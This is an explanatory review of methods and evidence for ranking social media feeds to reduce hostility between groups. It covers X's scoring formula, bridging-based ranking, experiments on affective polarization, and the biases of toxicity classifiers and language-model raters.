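# Ranking social media feeds for social cohesion: methods, evidence and legitimacy

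## How social media feeds are ranked and what ranking for cohesion changes

A social media feed is an ordered list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter) puts together each time someone opens the app. Software chooses the order because nobody could read every post. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that people on Twitter write about 400 million posts a day and that each person reads a few hundred. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely they are to draw clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Critics have long suspected that this rewards hostility between political, ethnic or religious groups. In response, researchers and a few platforms have built feeds, and tools to use alongside them, to reduce that hostility.

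### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its ranking code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) starts from the finished timeline in the 2025 version of that code and traces each decision back to its source. Slightly simplified, the software works in four steps.

1. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has reacted to before. Filters then drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.
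2. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability of 15 different reactions from this particular user, such as a like, a reply or a repost.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a number, called a weight, and adds the results into one score. It then adjusts the score, for instance by marking down posts from accounts the user does not follow.
4. It sorts the posts by score and slots in advertisements and other items.

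X put out new code in January 2026, a release that PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* covered at the time, and updated it in May. The notes that X (2026) published with the May update describe the same outline with a newer model, one adapted from the company's Grok language model. They also give the formula:

Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one reaction, and the sum covers all reactions. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, so the formula already lowers the scores of posts likely to make the user block the author.

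The ranking depends heavily on the weights, and X does not publish the ones it uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in the 2025 code, all set to zero as placeholders. The best-known figures come from a 2023 document accompanying Twitter's code, which gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author then engaged with the reply. As an invented example, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like is worth 1 and a reply 27, post A scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 and ranks above post A, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it.

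### Why engagement may favour hostile posts

The formula counts all replies the same, whether they thank, joke or argue. If post B insults the user's political party, the user's angry reply counts in the post's favour.

Ovadya (2022) argued in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that engagement-based ranking changes what people write as well as what they read. On this account, people have good evolutionary reasons to notice when someone tells them that an enemy threatens their families, so divisive posts attract attention whether or not they are true. Engagement-based ranking then shows those posts to more people. Politicians, journalists and others who need an audience see what succeeds and produce more of it. Ovadya acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much ranking adds to division, partly because platforms share so little data.

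Early evidence could not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom users choose to follow. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) linked posts about the political out-group (the people on the other side) to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter. But their data were correlational, and they said the role of the platforms' algorithms was unclear. A user who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ranked, so isolating the effect of ranking requires comparing two orderings for the same user.

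In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a reverse-chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey marketplace. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. To represent the reverse-chronological feed, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet: whether it was political, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel about each political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

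The algorithm's selection was angrier and more hostile than the chronological set. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on the usual spread of answers) higher, and animosity towards the out-group was 0.24 SD higher. The algorithm's selection also made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% contained out-group animosity, compared with 38%.

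Tweets from the reader's out-group made up 16% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, compared with 11% of those in the chronological set. This counts against the popular explanation that algorithms divide people by hiding the other side from them. People saw more of their opponents and liked them less, which casts doubt on the idea that exposure alone will help.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the algorithmic feed, so a defender of engagement ranking can argue that it gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues' last question asked participants about this directly. Participants wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones across all tweets (0.06 SD), but less for political tweets (−0.18 SD). At least for politics, then, what people react to differs from what they say they want.

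Ranking by what users say they want has drawbacks, and many platforms already do it in part. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, including staff of seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the group agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use those predictions in ranking, though engagement still dominates. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's roughly twenty tweets solely by whether the person wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties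 in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, the feed became much less hostile and did not tilt further towards the reader's own side, so a modest extra rule may be enough to reduce hostility substantially. With only about twenty tweets to choose from per person, this evidence is suggestive at best.

The main comparison also has limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The researchers did not track participants' feelings over time, so they could not tell whether the feelings lasted. They cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which different rankings did not significantly change users' general feelings towards the parties over periods of up to three months. They also could not measure how ranking affects what people choose to write, which was the effect that worried Ovadya most. If years of being rewarded by the algorithm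 had already made the accounts people follow angrier, the chronological feed would contain some of that anger, and the comparison would understate the harm.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. They measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those the algorithm pushed upwards. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

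Epstein and colleagues suspect that a user who replies to object to a post may teach the algorithm to supply more posts they object to. In their data, users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values. Replies fitted users' values much less well, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative (−0.07). The researchers say that nobody has yet tested the suspected loop causally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. Stanford's summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), goes further and states that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper does not support that claim for engagement in general, since likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern. A post can also conflict with a reader's values without being hostile. For example, a post that praises tradition may not appeal to some readers, but it need not insult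 anyone.

### Measuring dislike between groups

Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Neighbours who disagree about taxes can still trust each other with their house keys, and people who agree on most policies may still dislike each other. Most efforts described here aim to reduce the dislike, not the disagreement.

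Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The measure is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. If a month on a different feed raises the second rating to 27, the gap falls to 53.

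However, the gap can shrink even when a person likes the other party less. If the same person had cooled towards both parties, to 70 and 20, the gap would have fallen to 50. It therefore helps to look at the rating of the other party separately. Milli and colleagues used neither measure. They asked after each tweet whether the reader now felt worse or better about each side, so their −0.17 SD is an immediate reaction and can't be converted into thermometer degrees.

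### What ranking for cohesion changes

Ranking for cohesion keeps most of the existing system. The software still gathers posts, makes predictions and sorts, but designers change the score by adding a term for a quality they want more of or subtracting one for a quality they want less of. Posts move up (upranking) or down (downranking) without being deleted.

Suppose a classifier, a model that scores posts for some property, estimates a 90% chance that post B in the earlier example is hostile and a zero chance that post A is. If the designer gives hostility a weight of −0.6, post B's score falls by 0.54 to 0.31, below post A's. With a weight of −0.3, it falls only to 0.58, and post B stays on top. The designer has to judge which weight is right, because facts about the posts don't determine it.

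A research team at Northwestern University (2026) built a feed that downranks "super-posters", the few people who post enormously often, and makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. The team compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one over two months, surveying participants every week.

Ranking can penalise hostility or reward appeal across a divide. Ovadya named the second approach bridging-based ranking in his 2022 report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He defined it as ranking that rewards behaviour that bridges divides, for example by favouring posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences. In an example he drew up with the researcher Luke Thorburn, there are two parties, green and blue, and a feed ranks posts for Igor, a green. Engagement-based ranking infers Igor's party from his behaviour and shows him what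 other greens reacted to. Under bridging-based ranking, the top post is by someone outside the green party, because it is the only one that members of both parties actively liked, and the most divisive post comes last. Ovadya and Thorburn later extended the idea to other systems that steer attention, including online consultations and moderated public meetings.

Showing people more posts from the other side is different from ranking for cohesion, and riskier. Ovadya cited evidence that it can increase polarization. He also rejected the chronological feed as a remedy because it rewards whoever posts most.

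Some interventions don't change the order of the feed. With Community Notes, which Twitter started as Birdwatch, users write short notes that add context to a post, and a note appears widely only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Other interventions use messages or conversations, often outside social media. The United Nations, for instance, used the online dialogue tool Remesh in war-torn Libya to find views shared across the country's divides.

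Anyone who designs or judges such a system has two questions to answer: does it work, and who may do it, on what terms?

Reducing hostility in a feed is much easier than reducing it among the public. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted tweets by what users wanted, the new feed contained less hostility than Twitter's, which would count as success if hostile posts were the only measure. But readers' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

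Even if ranking for cohesion has real effects, there is still the question of who may do it. Ovadya argued that no ranking is neutral, since every order rewards something, and that this weakens the objection to choosing an order that rewards bridging. That seems right, but it does not show that a platform's owner, a government or an AI model is entitled to choose how warmly citizens should feel towards one another. Ovadya himself trusted neither companies nor incumbent politicians with the choice, and critics of his proposal worried that it would stifle activism that a democracy needs. The choice is also hard to check. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company has not released, including the live ranking weights. X could change what its feed rewards, and nobody outside the company could tell from the published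 code.

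## Choosing what the feed should reduce and what it should leave alone

"Less hostility" is too vague to put into a ranking formula. A designer has to decide what the new feed should reduce, how to measure it, and which kinds of conflict to leave alone.

### Conflict transformation

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, borrowed his answer from peacebuilding, the profession that grew up after the Second World War to help divided societies. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, he contrasted conflict resolution, which tries to end a conflict, with conflict transformation, which tries to change how people conduct it. Conflict transformation treats conflict as normal and as part of how societies change. Stray's example is democracy, in which people vote instead of fighting. He also said that after a bad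 argument everyone feels worse, and someone may have said things they can't take back, while in a good one people find out where they disagree and keep their respect for each other, even if neither has changed their mind.

Ovadya and Thorburn adopted Stray's term to explain what bridging is for. They want to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, which they hope will make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They reject the idea that bridging means getting everyone to believe the same things. Their emphasis differs slightly from Stray's, since he is mostly concerned with how people fight and they with how people regard each other.

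Stray argues against aiming for consensus because the two sides of American politics are so evenly matched that neither can remove the other, so he thinks people will have to go on disagreeing. Ovadya and Thorburn don't aim for it because they value pluralism for its own sake. A consensus can also be wrong. Most Americans once disapproved of interracial marriage, and a feed that rewarded agreement would have held back the minority who rightly accepted it.

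This suggests testing any proposed target by asking whether it could improve while everyone's views on policy stayed the same. The feeling thermometer passes, because someone can rate the other party 40 instead of 25 and still want the same tax rate. The number of issues on which the parties agree fails, because it can rise only if some people change their views.

### Five candidate targets

Affective polarization is the usual target. Political scientists have tracked it since the 1970s with feeling thermometers, which ask people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, 2024) cites research linking it to damaged family relationships and discrimination at work. The paper reports on the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which tested 25 short treatments, such as videos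 and quizzes, on 32,059 American partisans. The results suggest that thermometer ratings track behavior. When participants were given 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party, the treatments that raised the ratings also tended to make people more generous (a correlation of 0.83 across treatments).

Support for political violence is the most serious of the five and the hardest to show progress on. People who received no treatment averaged 10.8 on a 100-point scale of support for partisan violence, compared with 68.1 for partisan animosity, the study's term for dislike of the other party. The average for violence has little room to fall, and it may not reveal the few people near the top of the scale, who pose the danger.

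Social trust, meaning trust in people generally, is an attractive target because it isn't about political parties and because cooperation and trade depend on it. It also seems to respond to ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, and trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The drawback is that a feed can raise people's trust without making those around them more trustworthy, so the added trust can be misplaced.

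False beliefs about what others think are probably the easiest target to defend, because there is a right answer to move people towards. Partisans overestimate how many of their opponents would support undemocratic actions. When Voelkel and colleagues showed people the true survey figures, support for undemocratic practices on their own side, such as refusing to accept a lost election, fell by 5.8 points and support for violence by 1.6. They think feeds probably contribute by making extreme and unrepresentative opponents prominent. Downranking super-posters, which Northwestern tested, is one way to make a feed more representative. But a feed may correct such beliefs much less effectively than a direct message. Stray and colleagues found no effect on how much support for partisan violence people perceived. And if opponents really do hold an alarming view, an accurate feed should let people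 find out.

Visible hostility is the only one of the five targets that ranking changes directly. Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing posts. On that view, a designer should focus on those posts, since changing how much people see of the other side or restoring chronological order is less precise. Reducing abuse in the feed also helps the people it is aimed at, even if nobody's attitudes change. However, a designer can meet this target just by hiding posts, and a hostility classifier may also flag justified anger.

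### When one target improves and another gets worse

The choice of target matters because these targets do not all move together. Voelkel and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between treatments' effects on partisan animosity and their effects on support for violence. The 98 academics and 51 practitioners they asked to forecast the results had expected a correlation of about 0.5. With only 25 treatments the estimate is rough, but even the top of a conventional 95% interval, which runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, is below the forecasts. Effects on animosity were also weakly correlated with effects on support for undemocratic practices (0.25), but strongly correlated with effects on social trust (0.73).

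A treatment can reduce partisan animosity while increasing support for partisan violence, so a designer who measures only animosity can miss a harm. In one treatment, participants watched a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had broken down, ending with scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and then answered questions about how they could protect democracy. Partisan animosity fell by between 3.4 and 5.1 points, judging from the treatment's rank among the 25, and support for undemocratic practices fell by 4.7 points. But support for partisan violence rose by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The researchers suggest that some of these participants saw the Capitol attack as a legitimate protest.

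Three other treatments lowered animosity but raised support for undemocratic practices. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Reducing Partisan Hostility Can Be Surprisingly Simple*, writing about a likable person from the other party raised that support by 2.0 points. Telling people that most Americans belong to an exhausted majority tired of political conflict raised it by 1.0 point, while cutting animosity by more than 10. A one-point rise among 200 estimated effects deserves little weight by itself. The weak correlations are better evidence, and they imply that anyone who cares about violence or democratic norms has to measure them separately from animosity.

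### Whether affective polarization matters for democracy

Much of the concern about affective polarization rests on the idea that people who despise the other side will excuse anything their own side does. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes a field divided among scholars who foresee dire consequences, scholars who doubt the link, and a more cautious group in between.

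The best-known researchers to doubt that affective polarization has political consequences are Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*. In five experiments with 12,341 participants, they used several methods to change how people felt about the other party, then measured political outcomes, including how people reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress. They reversed the equivalent of three decades of change in affective polarization, but found effects only on general questions about personal relations and no evidence of effects on many political outcomes.

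Newer evidence from outside the United States suggests the opposite. Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment in nine democracies, which the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* summarises. They told a third of the participants that people on opposite sides often have much in common and asked them to name at least three similarities. These participants' feelings towards opponents improved by 3 to 10 points out of 100. They also became less willing to discriminate against opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and more willing to compromise. But the exercise had no effect in the United States.

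Berntzen suggests that American polarization may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. That can't be the whole explanation, because Broockman and colleagues did reduce it, and so did most treatments in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. The Bergen result is also ambiguous, because listing what you share with opponents might make you more tolerant without first making you like them more. In that case, the experiment is weaker evidence about dislike than it seems.

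Both findings may be right for their own countries. The American data also partly support the worry that animosity harms democracy. Voelkel and colleagues found that treatments that lowered animosity tended to lower people's willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party (a correlation of 0.56), though only the four treatments with the largest effects on animosity lowered that willingness significantly. And no short experiment can show what decades of mutual dislike have done to a country's parties and institutions. Still, an American platform that lowers affective polarization should not assume it is protecting democracy. The safer justification is that people will get on better with their relatives, colleagues and neighbours, which is a more modest but worthwhile result.

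### Objections to reducing conflict

Anger has driven much justified social change, and a calmer feed might weaken it. *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde's (2022) critique in Tech Policy Press of an early version of Ovadya's proposal, asked whether climate campaigners should have to soften alarming news. Clyde feared that a system pushed too hard towards bridging would start to treat pluralism as the problem, and he argued that society sometimes needs extreme positions to move forward. He also doubted that any metric could capture what makes deliberation democratic. He wrote that when citizens meet for several days to discuss an issue, what matters is that they leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection, whether or not their views have moved closer together.

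Ovadya conceded much of this. He thought it plausible that heavy-handed bridging could stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism. He proposed that researchers learn to tell constructive from destructive conflict, perhaps from the way users interact, and that democratic processes set the goals. This is a reasonable research programme, but a designer who has to choose weights today still has no answer to Clyde's objection.

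Hendrix argued to Stray that worrying about polarization was misplaced while American democracy was eroding and people of colour were suffering the harm. Stray accepted most of the premise but said that a democracy needs peace as well as justice. He wanted a "just peace", an idea from the study of how wars should end: unless a settlement deals with the underlying injustice, the fighting will start again. A feed can help make people calmer, but it can't remove injustice by, for example, reforming a police department.

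The objection is strongest against particular scoring rules. One ranking that Stray and colleagues tested lowers a post's score for moral outrage as well as for insults and attacks on identity. Someone describing a wrongful arrest may express strong moral outrage without insulting anyone. A designer could drop the outrage penalty and keep the others, though the ranking might then reduce polarization less. The ranking with all the penalties significantly reduced affective polarization and a version with none did not, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test each penalty separately, so nobody knows how much the outrage penalty contributed.

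Another worry is that some divides should stay unbridged, because one of the groups is abhorrent or rejects other people's human rights. Ovadya and Thorburn raise this worry but leave open when bridging is appropriate. Stray argues that nearly half of Americans have different concerns from the other half, and that neither peace nor justice will get far if people can't discuss those concerns, valid or not. That argument works for two large parties but not for a Jewish user and a neo-Nazi, and no feed should count it as a success if the Jewish user warms to the neo-Nazi. A workable rule is to aim only at divides between groups that accept each other as equal citizens. Deciding which divides qualify is a political decision, so it matters who sets the target.

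Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and right can share a prejudice against a disadvantaged group, and say designers may therefore need extra constraints on what counts as bridging. Suppose a town is 45% red, 45% blue and 10% members of a minority, and a post blames the minority for crime. Eighty per cent of reds and 80% of blues approve of it, but only 2% of the minority do. If a post's score is the lowest approval rate among the groups counted, this one scores 0.80 when the system counts only reds and blues, and 0.02 when it also counts the minority.

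Adding the minority to the calculation solves this case but creates two problems. The system has to know or infer who belongs to the minority, which many members may not want. Every group included also gets something close to a veto, so a prejudiced group could bury posts that defend the minority. A separate rule against posts that demean a group avoids both problems, if the classifier recognises politely worded prejudice.

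Agonistic theorists object to harmony as a goal. Chantal Mouffe, the best known of them, holds that conflict is a permanent part of democratic politics and that talking about consensus tends to hide who has lost. She thinks democracy should turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight over real alternatives but accept each other's right to do so. This is close to conflict transformation, and Stray and colleagues cite agonistic theory in support of their own aim. But adversaries don't have to like each other, so an agonist could accept lower support for violence as a target and still see no reason for a platform to raise anyone's thermometer rating.

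### A worked choice: a town dispute over policing

Imagine a town arguing about its police. One camp wants to move money from patrols to social services and set up a civilian oversight board. The other wants more patrols after a run of burglaries. Most of the argument takes place on a local social network, whose designers want to make the debate less bitter. They might choose their measures like this.

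| Measure | What the designers want | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support for threats or violence against officers, protesters or councillors | A fall | Violence is destructive whoever is right about policing |
| Each camp's error about the other's views | A fall | Surveys can supply the true figure |
| Insults and threats against residents in the feed | A fall | They drive people out of the argument |
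| Dislike between the camps | A fall, as a secondary aim | Neighbours have to live together, but need not be friends |
| The gap between the camps on the budget and the oversight board | No target | This is the dispute itself, and residents should settle it |
| Reach of posts about police misconduct or burglaries, including angry ones | No fall | The town needs the information |
| Complaints to the police and attendance at council meetings | No fall | These are the peaceful ways to pursue a grievance |
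| Distrust of the police department | No target | It should depend on how the police behave |

For the second measure, the designers could ask supporters of more patrols what percentage of the other camp wants to abolish the police. If they guess 60% and the true figure is 15%, the error is 45 points, which a better feed should reduce.

The designers then give the new feed to a randomly chosen half of the users and leave the other half on the old one. Suppose that after three months, dislike between the camps is 4 points lower among people with the new feed, and they see a third fewer insults. Suppose also that posts by residents describing how officers stopped and searched them reach half as many people, and that users of the new feed know less about these searches and file fewer complaints, although officers search them just as often. In that case the feed has suppressed the grievance as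 well as the insults, and part of the drop in dislike may come from people not knowing what is happening to their neighbours.

The designers should look at results for the most heavily policed neighbourhood separately, because a town-wide average can hide changes among a few hundred residents. They should also check whether support for the oversight board has fallen only among users of the new feed. People may change their minds for good reasons, but if they did so after the feed stopped showing them posts about the searches, the designers should remove the penalty that hid those posts and rerun the test, even if dislike between the camps rises again.

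## Scoring posts for appeal across groups and for hostility

After the designers in the policing example have chosen what to measure, they still need to score every post. They can calculate the score from people's reactions or use a classifier to score the text. They can also insert or replace posts, or give politically extreme accounts less weight. These methods need different data and fail in different ways.

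### Diverse approval computed from reactions

A post has diverse approval when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Measuring this requires reactions to each post and a way to sort users into groups. The clearest formula comes from Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations used in Taiwan and elsewhere. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike, so nobody has to say which party they support.

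The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, calls its score group-informed consensus. For each group, the software calculates

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results across groups. The extra 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting for too much. If a group has cast two votes on a statement, both in favour, the result is 3/4 instead of a perfect 1.

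Multiplying the groups' support rates greatly lowers a statement's score when any one group strongly opposes it. With four groups, a statement that 75% of each group supports scores about 0.32. A statement with 95% support in three groups and 10% in the fourth scores about 0.09, although its average support is almost the same. The aim was to prevent large groups from outvoting a small one.

Now take two groups, red and blue, each of which has cast 100 votes on four posts.

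| Post | Red approvals | Blue approvals | Average approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan post | 80 | 10 | 45% | 0.09 |
| Compromise proposal | 40 | 35 | 37.5% | 0.14 |
| Accurate report on a disputed issue | 55 | 15 | 35% | 0.09 |
| Cat picture | 60 | 60 | 60% | 0.36 |

The partisan post scores 81/102 × 11/102, or about 0.09. The compromise proposal scores higher despite its lower average, as a designer would hope. But the cat picture scores far higher than either, and the accurate report scores no higher than the partisan post. The votes don't show whether blue users rejected a post because it insulted them or because it told them something unwelcome.

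Vague posts also score well. ICIP's *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an article from a Catalan peace institute, points out that people agree more easily on platitudes about a harmonious future than on the exact clauses of a peace agreement. Some of the top statements in a series of dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders were similarly vague. Still, the same dialogues produced five demands to world leaders that each had over 90% support on both sides, so the method can find real common ground. It helped that the participants had joined to look for common ground, whereas most people use social media for other reasons.

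The formula is also less reliable in a feed than in a consultation. Polis shows people statements in a partly random order, so every group votes on most of them, whereas a feed mostly shows posts to people who are likely to react. If no blue user sees the partisan post, the blue result is (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 0.5, and the post's score rises from 0.09 to 0.40, the highest of the four. A designer would have to show new posts to a sample of each group first, or ignore the score until each group has cast a minimum number of votes.

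Likes and replies are also poor substitutes for votes. An insult can draw engagement from both camps, because one enjoys it and the other is furious at being its target. An algorithm from CNetS, a network-science centre at Indiana University, therefore combines the range of political views among the people who engage with a post with the emotions in their responses. It moves posts that provoke toxic responses down, even if their audience is diverse.

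### Controversial topics and the topic-aware remedy

*Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) applied bridging-based ranking to a dataset of 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A naive version, which compared all links with each other, could raise the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The two results may be connected, since a feed with less politics probably also has fewer links to unreliable political sites. If so, restoring the political links would undo part of the gain in quality.

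The researchers suggest that bridging may need to account for topic if a platform wants to keep all topics represented. A simple way is to compare posts only with others on the same topic. Suppose the partisan post, the compromise proposal and the accurate report are all about the town's police, while the cat picture belongs under pets. If each topic gets one place in the feed, policing appears again, but the compromise proposal takes that place and the accurate report stays hidden.

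Dividing each score by the average for its topic still leaves the report below the cat picture. The three policing posts average about 0.10, so the report gets 0.8, the proposal gets 1.4 and the cat picture, alone in its topic, gets 1.0. If the policing topic were full of partisan posts and averaged 0.05, the report would score 1.7 and rank above the cat picture.

So the remedy works for topics, which is all the researchers propose it for, but it does much less for an accurate post that one side dislikes. Protecting such posts requires a separate measure of accuracy or source quality. Someone also has to make the editorial decisions about how broad a topic is and how many places it gets.

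### Classifiers for curiosity, compassion, insult and outrage

A classifier needs only the text of a post, so it can score the post before anyone reacts and without data on users' politics. Building one the traditional way requires people to rate thousands of examples. For two of their five rankings, Stray and colleagues used ready-made classifiers from the Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Other companies' software sends it a text and gets back scores between 0 and 1. Perspective began in 2017 by scoring toxicity, and Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging attributes" such as compassion and curiosity (trying to understand another person or idea better). Jigsaw trained the newer classifiers on human ratings of 11,973 online comments.

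One of the rankings averages six qualities: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other starts from the same average and subtracts penalties:

Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Toxicity here is the average of four scores, for toxicity itself, insult, identity attack and threat. Persuasion is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a third number that combines moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation (treating people as inferior or as not belonging). The researchers combined those three because their scores rose and fell together. As a result, moral outrage has a weight of only 1/18, compared with 1/6 for each positive quality. But a post that scores highly on outrage will often score highly on the other two, and the three together can lower its score by up to 1/6.

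Even penalties of this size can change which post ranks higher. The scores in the following example are invented, but the weights are real. A resident describes how officers searched her son, and the classifiers give her post 0.9 for personal story, 0.5 for reasoning and 0.4 for compassion. A thank-you note to a bakery gets 0.9 for respect and 0.6 for affinity. On the positive qualities alone, the resident's post ranks higher, by 0.30 to 0.25. If it also gets 0.9 for moral outrage, 0.6 for alienation and 0.3 for scapegoating, its total drops by 0.10 to 0.20, and it ranks below the bakery note.

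Jigsaw's classifiers did well on test comments. A standard measure is the chance that a classifier scores a random comment with some quality above a random comment without it. That chance was 86% for affinity, 87% for curiosity, 91% for compassion, 93% for moral outrage and 97% for insult. The nuance classifier also scored well, at 88%, but Stray and colleagues dropped it because it turned out to measure mostly comment length. They also dropped the profanity classifier because it too often flagged constructive posts.

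Classifiers that read text can do little with pictures, so in the experiment, photos and videos without any text stayed where the platform had put them. A classifier's score can also be hard to explain to the person who wrote the post, so ICIP considers classifiers less suitable where transparency and fair procedure are critical.

### Prompting a language model

A designer can now skip most of the rating work by describing the desired quality to a language model. For the ranking called Challenging Stereotypes, the researchers sent posts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with one long prompt. The model had to explain the post, checking for sarcasm, describe its tone and which political groups would like it, and then fill in a form. One question on the form was whether the post was ideologically surprising. The prompt gave Texas producing more solar power than California as an example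 of something surprising, and a Republican arguing for lower taxes as an example of something unsurprising. Other questions covered where the post stood on a seven-point political scale and whether it was frivolous, outrageous, conspiratorial or pessimistic.

For most of these properties, the software used a score between 0 and 1. Team members chose the cut-offs by labelling posts themselves. For example, a post was eligible only if it scored below 0.66 for outrage-bait and was not close to either end of the political scale.

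The wording of a prompt matters as much as the weights in a formula and is easier to overlook. This prompt had the model mark a post as conspiratorial if it was sincerely conspiratorial or if it "promotes/reflects a lack of social trust". The model could therefore mark a resident's post as conspiratorial for expressing well-founded distrust of the police.

For its Diverse Approval ranking, the same experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller language model, in place of voters. The model rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post. A post counted as bridging if both ratings were at least 3. This solves the problem of missing votes, since the model can rate a post that nobody in one party has seen. But the ratings are predictions about imaginary people, and the researchers did not systematically check them. If Republicans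 would give a post a 3 and the model predicts a 2, the post is excluded, even if the prediction for Democrats is accurate. Newer models may be more accurate, but a designer would still need to compare their ratings with those of actual voters.

### Errors by dialect, language and political side

Most of what researchers know about such errors concerns Perspective's toxicity score, which they have studied for almost a decade. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or examined the service, and reports that it disproportionately flags African-American English, posts by and about LGBT people, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Early on, Perspective rated even the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A feed that subtracts points for toxicity would therefore push down some people's harmless posts more than others'.

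Toxicity scores also depend on language. Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. With the weight of 1/8 that Stray and colleagues gave to toxicity, the English insult would lower a post's score by 0.12 and the Hindi one by about 0.01.

Some errors arise because the classifier scores each text without its context. It can label a reply that condemns hatred as hateful, and it tends to miss hostility that doesn't use hostile words. On tweets by members of Congress, its scores matched human judgements of incivility poorly, with an F1 score of at most 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The scores have also changed without warning. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test sentences with a later version, about half as many counted as toxic. A similar change could alter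 a platform's ranking without anyone there having changed it.

Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. These figures also do not carry over directly to a prompted language model, which can take context into account if the designer supplies it. Language models may still share some of the same weaknesses, because Google and others used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from their models' training data. Those models may therefore have been trained on less text in the dialects that Perspective wrongly flagged.

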